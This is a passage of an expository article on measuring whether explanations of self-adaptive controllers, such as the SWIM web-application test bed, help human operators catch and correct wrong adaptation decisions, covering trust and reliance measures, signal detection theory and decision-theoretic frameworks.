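# Measuring whether explanations of automated adaptation improve operator oversight

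## What does the operator of a self-adaptive system oversee?

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs. Examples include a cloud service that starts more machines when traffic rises and a bike-sharing scheme whose software chooses which docking stations get more bicycles. Research on such systems picked up after IBM launched its Autonomic Computing initiative in 2001, and one motive was to take people out of the control loop. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* describes earlier human supervision as expensive and unreliable, since people make mistakes and struggle to react in time.

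People have since returned to self-adaptive systems in a different role, as operators responsible for supervising the running system, as distinct from the developers who built it and the end users it serves. Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop*, point out that many self-adaptive systems benefit from an operator, who brings expertise that the system lacks and can notice problems outside its data. Because modern controllers are hard to follow, researchers have begun to attach explanations to their decisions, partly on the grounds that explanations make this supervision possible. Only experiments with people can settle whether operators who get explanations catch and correct more wrong decisions, or merely report more trust and score better on comprehension questions.

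### A web application that reconfigures itself

SWIM, a simulated web application, is a common test bed in this field. Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan present it in *SWIM* as a substitute for real web servers, which are laborious to set up, slow to experiment on and impossible to test twice under exactly the same conditions. Their simulation of a 60-server cluster processes 18 hours of traffic, about 29 million requests, in five minutes on a laptop.

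A controller can adjust SWIM in two ways, by adding or removing servers and by turning the "dimmer" up or down. The dimmer is the probability that a response carries optional content such as advertisements or recommendations. Optional content earns money but takes computing power, so it slows the site down when traffic is heavy.

Three goals therefore pull against each other. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, wrote them as a single score, which their controller learns to make as large as possible over time:

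total reward = 4 × user satisfaction + 2 × revenue + 1 × running costs

User satisfaction depends only on the average response time. It scores +0.5 at 0.02 seconds or less, falls linearly to −0.5 at one second, and keeps falling more slowly after that. Revenue is the number of requests multiplied by the average earnings per request, which rise with the dimmer setting. Running costs count as a negative number, which falls further with each server in use. Any change to the configuration subtracts a further 0.1, which discourages needless switching. Metzger and colleagues chose the weights by experiment so that user satisfaction counts most but no goal dominates the other two.

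Researchers usually describe the controller with a model called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the standard account, and it maps onto SWIM easily:

- **Monitor.** The controller reads the request rate, the throughput and the response time.
- **Analyse.** It compares these readings with the goals and works out whether the site needs a change.
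- **Plan.** It picks the best available change, say one more server or a lower dimmer.
- **Execute.** It sends the command to the application. In the SWIM experiments of *POLARIS* (2025) a new server takes 60 seconds to come into service.
- **Knowledge.** All four steps draw on the same store of thresholds, models or learned experience.

The knowledge can be a simple rule. One script in *POLARIS* adds a server when the response time goes above 0.75 seconds, or lowers the dimmer if no spare server is left. Anybody can read that rule and predict what it will do. The controller of Metzger and colleagues instead uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. A neural network does both the analysis and the planning, and a person who inspects it finds only numerical weights, not a readable rule.

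Each pass through the cycle ends in an adaptation decision, in which the system either changes something or changes nothing. Metzger and colleagues describe a series of these decisions, made after more than 22,000 steps of training. At the start, ten servers are running and the dimmer is set to 0.1. Requests peak briefly, drop, then climb to a higher level and stay there. Over the same steps, the controller shuts down two servers and lowers the dimmer to zero, and it changes nothing from step 7 to step 13.

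Metzger and colleagues list three reasonable responses to the extra traffic: add servers and pay for them, lower the dimmer and lose revenue, or do nothing and let users wait. Their controller lowered the dimmer. Whether it should have depends on what the site's owner wants, which the controller represents only through the weights 4, 2 and 1. Developers write those weights by hand, which Metzger and colleagues name as a separate source of human error. The operator therefore oversees both the individual decisions and, less visibly, the goals behind them. Some facts that matter may also be missing from SWIM's measurements. If the extra requests came from bots, for example, the request rate, throughput and response time would look the same as for customers, and only a person with other information would know that the site was spending money to serve bots.

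### In the loop and on the loop

The operator can approve a change before it takes effect, veto it, or override it with a different one, for instance by starting a server instead of lowering the dimmer. They can also stop the controller, leaving the site in its current configuration, or change its goals. Changing the goals has the widest effect, because every later decision follows from them. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) includes a SWIM scenario in which optional content stops being a goal, the dimmer stays at zero, and the controller responds by cutting servers to save money.

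Which of these powers matter most depends on the arrangement. With a human in the loop, the controller proposes a change and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. (Li, Zhang and colleagues use "on the loop" more loosely, and include systems that learn their users' preferences.) An inattentive operator delays good decisions when in the loop and lets bad ones through when on the loop. Even an attentive operator on the loop has to intervene before the damage is done. Requiring approval also doesn't catch a controller that wrongly changes nothing, because there is no proposal to review. The SWIM controller made this mistake at every step from 7 to 13.

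### One explanation, and the claim made for it

Metzger and colleagues built a technique called XRL-DINE to open up their SWIM controller. They train a separate network for each of the three goals. Each network estimates, for every available action, how much of its own goal the system can expect to collect from then on. The controller adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest total. When the network for one goal would have picked another action by a wide enough margin, a dashboard marks the decision, and a template turns the disagreement into a sentence. Filled in for step 13, it reads:

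> To reach the goal Revenue, I should actually choose action Add Server. However, it is currently more important to choose action No Adaptation to achieve the goal User Satisfaction.

This is a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for choosing one option over a named alternative. The alternative here is adding servers. Servers bring in no revenue themselves, but having more of them would lighten the load on each, leaving room to turn the dimmer back up without making users wait.

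The dashboard also has bar charts, which show Add Server as a close second at step 13. Metzger and colleagues conclude from the charts that user satisfaction alone would not have tipped the choice towards No Adaptation; the small contribution of running costs did. An operator who read only the sentence would learn the largest reason but miss the decisive one. The operator would need to know about the running costs if the site's owner would happily have paid for another server that day.

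Researchers claim that explanations like this one build trust and help people find errors. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, call explanations crucial for gaining trust, and Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, list trust alongside easier debugging. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that transparency lets users understand how an adaptive system decides and so identify errors in its decisions. These claims are mostly reasons for doing the research, and the evaluations that follow often test something else. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, say that explanations are needed to foster trust, help people verify systems and support collaboration. Their own evaluation uses a simulated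 bike-sharing system and no human participants. It measures how often the software produces an explanation (99% of the time), how long it takes and how realistic the result is. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 papers and found no standard way to evaluate self-explanation. Some user studies exist, but the 73 participants in one by Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) were software engineers, not operators.

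Explanations also have drawbacks. Li, Adepu and colleagues name delayed action and the chance that the operator makes a bad judgement, and they conclude that it is not always obvious whether explaining improves the overall result. Three of the four methods that Gajcin and colleagues tested took between 35 and 191 seconds on average to generate one explanation. The fourth took under a millisecond, after many hours of training. An operator would have 60 seconds to veto a new SWIM server before it came into service.

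### Trust, comprehension, reliance and oversight quality

Part of the trouble is that "helping the operator" can mean four different things. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Comprehension is how well a person can answer questions about what the system did and why. Reliance is whether a person acts on the system's decision. Oversight quality is how well a person detects wrong decisions and corrects them in time, while leaving right ones alone.

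A SWIM operator may rate the controller highly and still override it whenever the server bill goes up, or explain perfectly why the dimmer is at zero and never ask whether the visitors are bots. Trust and understanding don't always increase together either. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, reports that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. Definitions of explanation in the field also tend to cover only understanding. In the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a working group defines an explanation as a representation of information that makes a representative member of its target group understand the thing being explained. An explanation can fully meet that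 definition while the operator goes on accepting bad decisions, because understanding how the controller reached a choice is not the same as judging whether the choice was right.

The link between trust and reliance has a longer history in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. They aim for appropriate reliance, where trust matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to overreliance, which here means accepting a wrong decision by the system, and too little leads to underreliance, which means rejecting a right one. For oversight, it is not enough for trust to match the automation's abilities on average. If a controller is right nine times out of ten, and an operator believes exactly that and accepts everything, the operator's trust is well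 calibrated but they catch none of the wrong decisions. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the automation can do, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

Automation bias is a common problem in which people rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking at the evidence themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). In SWIM, an operator makes an error of omission by overlooking an overload because the dashboard shows no warning, and an error of commission by approving the shutdown of two servers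 while response times are visibly climbing.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does. They also need epistemic access, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as sufficient knowledge of the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The other two conditions are self-control, which includes staying attentive, and fitting intentions, such as a willingness to make the effort. An explanation affects mainly epistemic access, and only part of it, since the sentence from step 13 gives a reason for the choice but doesn't predict what a veto would do. An explanation also cannot make a veto arrive in time or keep a tired operator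 alert.

The conditions also affect one another. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are self-reports and don't show which errors people caught, but they suggest that explanations may do little for an operator who has no real power to intervene. The four conditions test whether somebody is in a position to oversee, but they don't measure how many wrong decisions get past that person. Sterz and colleagues add that how much access or power a person needs varies with the context.

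Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. High-risk systems include safety components of critical infrastructure but not an ordinary web shop. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law that changed these dates took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

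## How can oversight be measured, and why do trust and comprehension scores not show it?

A dashboard that lets an operator understand and override a controller, as the AI Act will require for high-risk systems, doesn't guarantee that the operator will catch a bad decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe effective oversight as reliably reducing the risks of using a system, and argue that it depends on people reliably detecting errors. By that standard, testing whether explanations improve oversight requires showing people both right and wrong decisions and recording which ones they stop, which most common measures don't do.

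### From questionnaires to interventions

Researchers can ask people what they think of a system, test what they know about it, or watch what they do about its decisions. Trust questionnaires, which ask what people think, are the least direct measure of oversight. Participants rate how reliable the system seems, and researchers compare the average ratings with and without explanations. Trust scores have some use, since operators who distrust a controller may switch it off. But a rise in trust can be good or bad, depending on whether the operator trusted the controller too little or too much before, and the questionnaire doesn't show which. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. They point out that people may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, and that people who distrust a system may still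 have to rely on it.

Ratings of perceived usefulness have a similar problem. They can help predict whether operators will open the explanation panel, but an operator might rate explanations as useful because they no longer have to check the response times themselves, which is a bad sign for oversight.

Comprehension questions have right and wrong answers, so they don't depend on people's opinions of themselves or the system. A researcher might ask which goal tipped the SWIM controller's choice at step 13 and mark "running costs" as correct. Sometimes an operator who understands the reason for a decision can also tell that the decision is bad. For example, an operator who understands from an explanation that the controller gave no weight to a three-second response time will probably object. In other cases, such as a surge of bots, the operator needs facts that the controller never had. Comprehension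 can contribute to oversight, but a comprehension score doesn't show how often it does.

Researchers also ask participants to predict what the system will do next. This is harder than recalling an explanation because participants must understand how the controller works. However, someone can correctly predict a controller's faulty actions without recognizing them as faults. For example, an operator who knows that the controller cuts two servers whenever traffic dips can predict each cut without considering whether it is appropriate.

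Agreement is the simplest measure of behaviour. It is the share of the system's decisions that a person accepts. Some researchers instead use the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagreed change their answer to match the system's. For numerical settings there is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If an operator would have set the SWIM dimmer to 0.8, the controller recommends 0.2, and the operator settles on 0.5, the weight of advice is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that agreement doesn't separate people who followed the system from people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction and the weight of advice do separate them, but none of the three measures accounts for whether the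 advice was right.

Researchers can calculate rates of overreliance and underreliance by splitting reliance according to whether the system was right. These rates bear directly on oversight, but they are comparable only across studies that calculate them in the same way. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for overreliance that divides by all cases in which the person first disagreed with the system, including those in which the system was right. If an operator disagrees with the controller 20 times, is right in 10 of those cases and gives in on 4 of the 10, this formula gives an overreliance rate of 20%. Dividing by only the 10 cases in which the controller was wrong gives 40%.

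Even an operator who correctly rejects bad decisions may reject them too late or replace them with something worse. A veto that comes two minutes after the controller orders a new SWIM server doesn't prevent anything. The closest measures to oversight therefore include the time from decision to intervention and the quality of the operator's alternative. Because SWIM is a simulation, an experimenter can replay the same traffic with and without the operator's correction and compare the total reward. But the reward uses the controller's own weights, so if those weights are wrong, an operator who corrects for them will get a lower score.

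### Comparing answers before and after advice

Many experiments on AI advice use a two-step design. A participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and answers again. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out four outcomes for this design, following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
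|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the outcomes:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

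relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance both equal 1 for a person who always keeps their own answer when only they are right and always switches when only the system is right. Someone who never changes their answer scores 1 on relative self-reliance and 0 on relative AI reliance, so researchers have to report both.

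The outcomes can't be scored when the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. They also don't cover cases in which the person and the system are wrong in different ways, which can happen whenever there are more than two options. For example, the site may need another server when the operator wants to lower the dimmer and the controller advises doing nothing. With a human on the loop, there may be no first answer, because the controller has already acted by the time the operator looks. Researchers could make operators commit to an answer beforehand, but then they would be studying people who have to think about every decision, which on-the-loop operators don't have to do.

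A measure of oversight has to count every wrong decision the controller makes, whatever the operator would have done alone. Relative self-reliance leaves out the cases where the operator's first answer agrees with the controller's, which makes sense for studying how advice influences people but less sense for oversight. Suppose the controller makes ten wrong decisions, and the operator would have made the same mistake in five of them and lets those through. In the other five, the operator's first answer is right, and they stick to it four times. Relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, although six of the ten wrong decisions take effect. The five shared mistakes harm the site's owner just as much as the one where the operator switched to the controller's answer.

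### Signal detection: telling wrong from right, and being ready to object

Even when a study counts every decision, an operator can catch every error by vetoing everything, or avoid blocking any good change by vetoing nothing, without telling right decisions from wrong ones.

Signal detection theory separates two kinds of error that a plain accuracy score combines. Researchers use it for yes-or-no judgements based on noisy evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. In oversight, the operator judges whether an automated decision is wrong. Objecting to a wrong decision is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Objecting to a right decision is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection. Misses are therefore overreliance, and false alarms are underreliance.

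The theory assumes that each decision strikes the operator as more or less suspicious. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so some right decisions look bad and some wrong ones look fine. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the operator can't tell wrong decisions from right ones at all. The criterion, written c, is how suspicious a decision has to look before the operator objects. It is zero halfway between the two averages, positive for an operator who is reluctant to object, and negative for one who objects readily. The formulas are:

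d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why it matters to separate sensitivity from response bias, using two imaginary people who take a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know 50% of the new ones. Their memory is equally good, since d′, the measure of sensitivity, is 2 for both, but the second person is more willing to say that they have seen a face before. Average accuracy, at 84% for the first person and 74% for the second, would wrongly suggest that the first has the better memory.

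Wixted also describes the common mistake of testing people on only one type of item. If a system in an experiment is always right, participants who accept everything score 100%, and the researcher doesn't learn whether they would notice an error. If the system is always wrong, participants who reject everything score 100%, and the researcher doesn't learn whether they would accept a right decision. Experiments therefore need enough decisions of both types. When somebody catches every error, the hit rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to replace a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of wrong decisions, so a perfect score on ten becomes 0.95. Wixted prefers changing a procedure that produces many such scores. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally for right and wrong decisions, which researchers can't check from a single pair of rates. If they doubt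 this assumption, they can ask people how sure they are of each answer and use the ratings to calculate the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every level of readiness to object.

Langer and colleagues propose applying this framework to human oversight. They describe this as straightforward for inaccurate outputs, where a correct answer exists, and harder for unfair ones, where the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness. Adaptation decisions are often closer to the second case, since the right response to a rise in traffic depends on what the site's owner wants. An experimenter has to settle what the right response is before counting hits, and the easiest way is to plant clear faults, such as a controller that misreads the response time. Decisions to change nothing must also be classed as right or wrong, or the data will omit the controller's failures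 to act.

Langer and colleagues also list features of the task, the system and the person that may affect d′ and the criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also applies signal detection to monitoring, with the precondition that overseers can notice the relevant cues. Poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention or training can stop them from doing so. A low d′ can therefore have several causes, and an explanation will fix only some of them.

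### A worked example

Suppose that a controller makes 100 adaptations, of which 10 are wrong. An operator reviews all of them, once without explanations and once with. The numbers are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong adaptations vetoed (of 10) | 6 | 4 |
| Right adaptations vetoed (of 90) | 18 | 9 |
| Adaptations accepted | 76% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 85% |
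| Vetoes that were justified | 25% | 31% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Criterion c | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Total loss | 98 | 129 |

Accuracy is the number of wrong adaptations vetoed plus the number of right ones accepted. It is 6 + 72 = 78 without explanations and 4 + 81 = 85 with them. With explanations, the operator also agrees with the controller more often, so they would probably report more trust in it, and a larger share of their vetoes is justified. A researcher who measured accuracy, trust or the share of justified vetoes would conclude that the explanations worked, even though the operator vetoed fewer wrong adaptations.

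The signal detection measures don't support that conclusion. Without explanations, the hit rate is 0.6 and the false alarm rate is 0.2, so d′ = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. With explanations, the rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so d′ = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. The operator is no better at telling wrong adaptations from right ones. The criterion rises from 0.29 to 0.77, which means the operator needs more evidence before objecting and so objects less often to right and wrong adaptations alike. Accuracy still goes up, because 90 of the 100 adaptations are right and the operator accepts more of them. It would be higher still, at 90%, if the operator accepted all 100 without checking them.

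Whether the shift is harmful depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed error costs 20 and a needless veto costs 1, the total cost is 4 × 20 + 18 = 98 without explanations and 6 × 20 + 9 = 129 with them. Explanations save money if a missed error costs less than 4.5 times as much as a needless veto, and lose money if it costs more.

The cost ratio also shows where the operator's criterion should be. In signal detection theory, the criterion with the lowest expected loss is:

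c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(right decisions × cost of a needless veto) ÷ (wrong decisions × cost of a miss)]

With a d′ of 1.09, the best criterion is ln(90 ÷ 200) ÷ 1.09, or about −0.73. An operator using it would veto about 9 of the wrong adaptations and 51 of the right ones, and would lose about 72 points. With a d′ of 1.03, the lowest possible loss is about 74. So the slightly lower d′ accounts for only about 2 of the 31 points of extra loss, and the rest come from the operator moving further from the best criterion. With these losses per error, vetoing everything would lose 90 points, less than the operator lost in either condition. If errors are this serious, the owner should probably not let this controller act by itself.

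*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* mentions the irony that the people whose imperfections a system is meant to overcome end up supervising it. The example suggests that this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Without explanations, the operator is less accurate than the controller (78% against 90%), yet the operator's vetoes reduce the loss from 200 to 98. Overseers can help without deciding better than the system on average, but they need to be suspicious in roughly the right cases and ready enough to veto.

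Timing could reverse the result. Suppose that without explanations the operator has to study the raw measurements, and two of the six correct vetoes arrive after the change has taken effect. If a late veto prevents no loss, the operator stops only four errors and the loss rises to 6 × 20 + 18 = 138. If explanations let the operator make all four correct vetoes in time, the loss with explanations stays at 129, lower than without them. Accuracy scores and d′ will not reflect this difference unless the experimenter counts late vetoes as misses.

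Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind with real participants. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each. One group worked alone. Three others got a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools to explore other readings of the words. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. All three groups with a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The shift was 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation added and 0.21 with the exploration tools. The fifth group stayed close to the group that worked alone.

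People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, which is a strong conclusion to draw from online participants with varying knowledge of word puzzles. A hit in their experiment also means finding a theme, whereas a hit in oversight means catching the system's error. The study shows that an interface can change how much evidence people require without changing their accuracy, but not that the participants accepted more wrong advice.

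### How well could the operator have done?

Signal detection measures how well the operator performed, but not how well they could have performed with the information they had. A d′ of 1 might be poor for an operator with a full set of measurements and excellent for one who sees only the request rate.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This decision-maker sees each case, the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and knows how likely each of the two is to be right in cases like this one. On each case they then choose whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. Guo and colleagues use four scores:

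- R∅, the baseline, is the score from always following either the AI or the person, whichever is better overall.
- R, the benchmark, is the rational decision-maker's score when they choose case by case.
- B is the score that people actually get.
- Rᵐ is the score of a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as people did, but picks the best cases for doing so.

The difference R − R∅ is the most that anybody can gain from combining the person with the AI. The framework divides people's shortfall into two parts and measures both against it:

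reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R∅)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R∅)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, like a badly placed criterion, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, like a low d′. Both are measured in units of payoff, so a mistake that doesn't lower the payoff adds nothing to either loss. For example, if the AI and the person are equally bad at a task, it makes no difference whether the person follows the AI. A researcher who looked only at how often people accepted the advice could then report a serious reliance problem that didn't affect the payoff.

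Guo and colleagues re-analysed three published experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve results, which the original paper attributed to overreliance. The re-analysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. If that is right, designers who try to make people slightly more or less trusting overall are working on the smaller problem.

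An experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, was a poor test of human help because the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments. The same could happen in a study of adaptation if the controller is nearly always right and the participants have no information that the controller lacks. Explanations would then appear useless whatever their quality. In Lai and Tan's experiment, telling people how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, although the reliance loss was similar. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, instead of only describing how it reached its answer. The sentence that XRL-DINE produced for step 13 only describes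 how the controller reached its decision.

The framework needs an independent first answer from each person, which an operator on the loop doesn't give. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues treated the collected data as the whole truth, which gives the rational decision-maker a form of hindsight. This makes the benchmark too high and could inflate the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which errs toward too low a benchmark, and report that their conclusions held.

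According to a footnote in the paper, any explanation that a program computes from the case and the recommendation adds no information to them. It would therefore never change the choice of a rational decision-maker who already has both. Real operators can still benefit, because they don't have time to read every measurement or can't work out what the measurements imply. Explanations therefore help by making information easier to use, and researchers have to check that they do.

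Later work from the same group tries to put a number on this. *Explanations are a Means to an End* starts from the human's own decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines one form of an explanation's value as the expected gain in score for a rational agent who already knows what the human decided and now gets the explanation as well:

value = R(human decision + explanation) − R(human decision)

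If the value is zero, the explanation contains nothing useful that the human's decision didn't already reflect. In SWIM, this might happen with an operator who has watched the site for years and already reacts to everything the dashboard shows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends the idea to any source of information and any decision-maker, whether human, AI or a team of both. Its method can also measure how much a person could add to the AI's decisions, which is worth checking before designing an oversight role. For example, an operator has something to add if they know that a marketing campaign starts at noon, but may not if they see only the same three measurements as the controller. These values are upper limits because they measure what an ideal reader could gain, so an experiment is needed to find out how much people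 actually gain.

### Do the easy measures predict the hard ones?

Trust ratings and comprehension tests are much easier to run than experiments with planted errors, and could replace them if they predicted the results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). A proxy task is a simplified stand-in for the real task. Theirs was to predict the AI's decision about the nutritional content of a meal from its explanation. In one online experiment people did the proxy task, and in another they made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. The researchers also ran an in-person study in which participants thought aloud.

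Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real decision task. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people performed on the decision task either, even when the same people gave the ratings about that task. The study covered only one everyday task with online participants, so ratings may predict performance in other settings. But researchers who rely on ratings need to show that they do so in the setting being studied.

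Raees and Papangelis later reached a similar conclusion, that adding subjective measures to objective ones doesn't necessarily improve predictions of reliance. Part of the reason, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, is that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risks. A busy SWIM operator may accept changes without trusting them, because checking each one takes too long.

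People also don't always act on what they believe. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and to give a yes-or-no prediction. The estimates didn't translate consistently into the predictions, and people did better on the probability task. An operator might likewise understand that a shutdown is risky, say so when asked, and still let it through. A comprehension test would record the operator's understanding but not the decision.

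### Levels of evaluation and current practice

Doshi-Velez and Kim set out a widely used classification of evaluations in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal property of the explanation as a stand-in for its quality, without human participants. Gajcin and colleagues tested their bike-sharing explanations this way. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting what a model will do. In an application-grounded evaluation, people who do the job perform the real task. For instance, operators supervise a running website.

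Each level requires more resources than the last, which is why researchers use the less demanding ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. For oversight, somebody would have to show that explanations that do well on speed or realism also help people catch errors. The results of Buçinca and colleagues are a reason to doubt such links until someone has tested them.

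A high level of evaluation doesn't guarantee a good measure. If researchers gave a trust questionnaire to professional operators in a real control room, they still wouldn't know how many errors the operators catch. Counting hits and false alarms among students using SWIM would measure the right thing, but students may behave differently from operators. A convincing study needs to count hits and false alarms among professional operators.

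Raees and Papangelis's review found 729 results in two databases, going back to 2018, and kept only 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. It excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 are the more careful part of the literature. Sixteen of them report accuracy, 13 report overreliance and 8 report underreliance. Ten use relative AI reliance and nine use relative self-reliance. The studies averaged about 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, which about half of the papers acknowledge as a limitation. Seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

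The setting also differs from an operator's. In 20 of the 22 papers, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Most of the measures treat each decision as a separate question with a fixed correct answer, and the person either accepts or rejects the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly studied how reliance develops over time, or what happens when people can change the system's output instead of only accepting or refusing it. Their list of measures has none for how quickly people step in. An operator on the loop has to watch a long series of connected decisions, notice a bad one, and replace it with something better before it takes effect.

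Regulators face a similar problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with people, which take a lot of resources and have to cover many settings. An inspector with a checklist could confirm in minutes that the SWIM dashboard has an explanation panel and a veto button, but finding out how many bad changes get past the operator would take an experiment.

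## Can a contrastive explanation help people reject a wrong plan?

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) asked people to judge plans, half of which were wrong. Because the experimenters knew which plans were wrong, the judgments can be scored as hits and false alarms.

The plans were routes for a mobile robot in an office building, but the problem is similar to SWIM's in that three goals conflict and the planner combines them in a weighted sum. Garlan also helped build SWIM, and his talk slides, *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), present the robot explanations as part of a wider effort to explain MAPE-K controllers' decisions.

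### How the method finds an alternative

The robot has to reach a goal quickly, without hitting obstacles and without driving through areas where it would disturb people. The direct route is short but passes obstacles and private offices. The planner gives every possible plan a total cost and picks the cheapest:

total cost = k₁ × travel time + k₂ × expected collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

The weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ represent how much each quality matters. The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states the robot can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability of each outcome. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, unlike travel time and collisions, so the designers set a penalty for each kind of area. The explanation gives the number of somewhat or very intrusive places on the route, because the sum of the penalties would mean nothing to a reader.

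To explain a plan, the software looks for the best plan that it would have chosen if one quality had mattered more:

1. It picks one quality of the chosen plan, say a travel time of five minutes.
2. It sets a better target for that quality.
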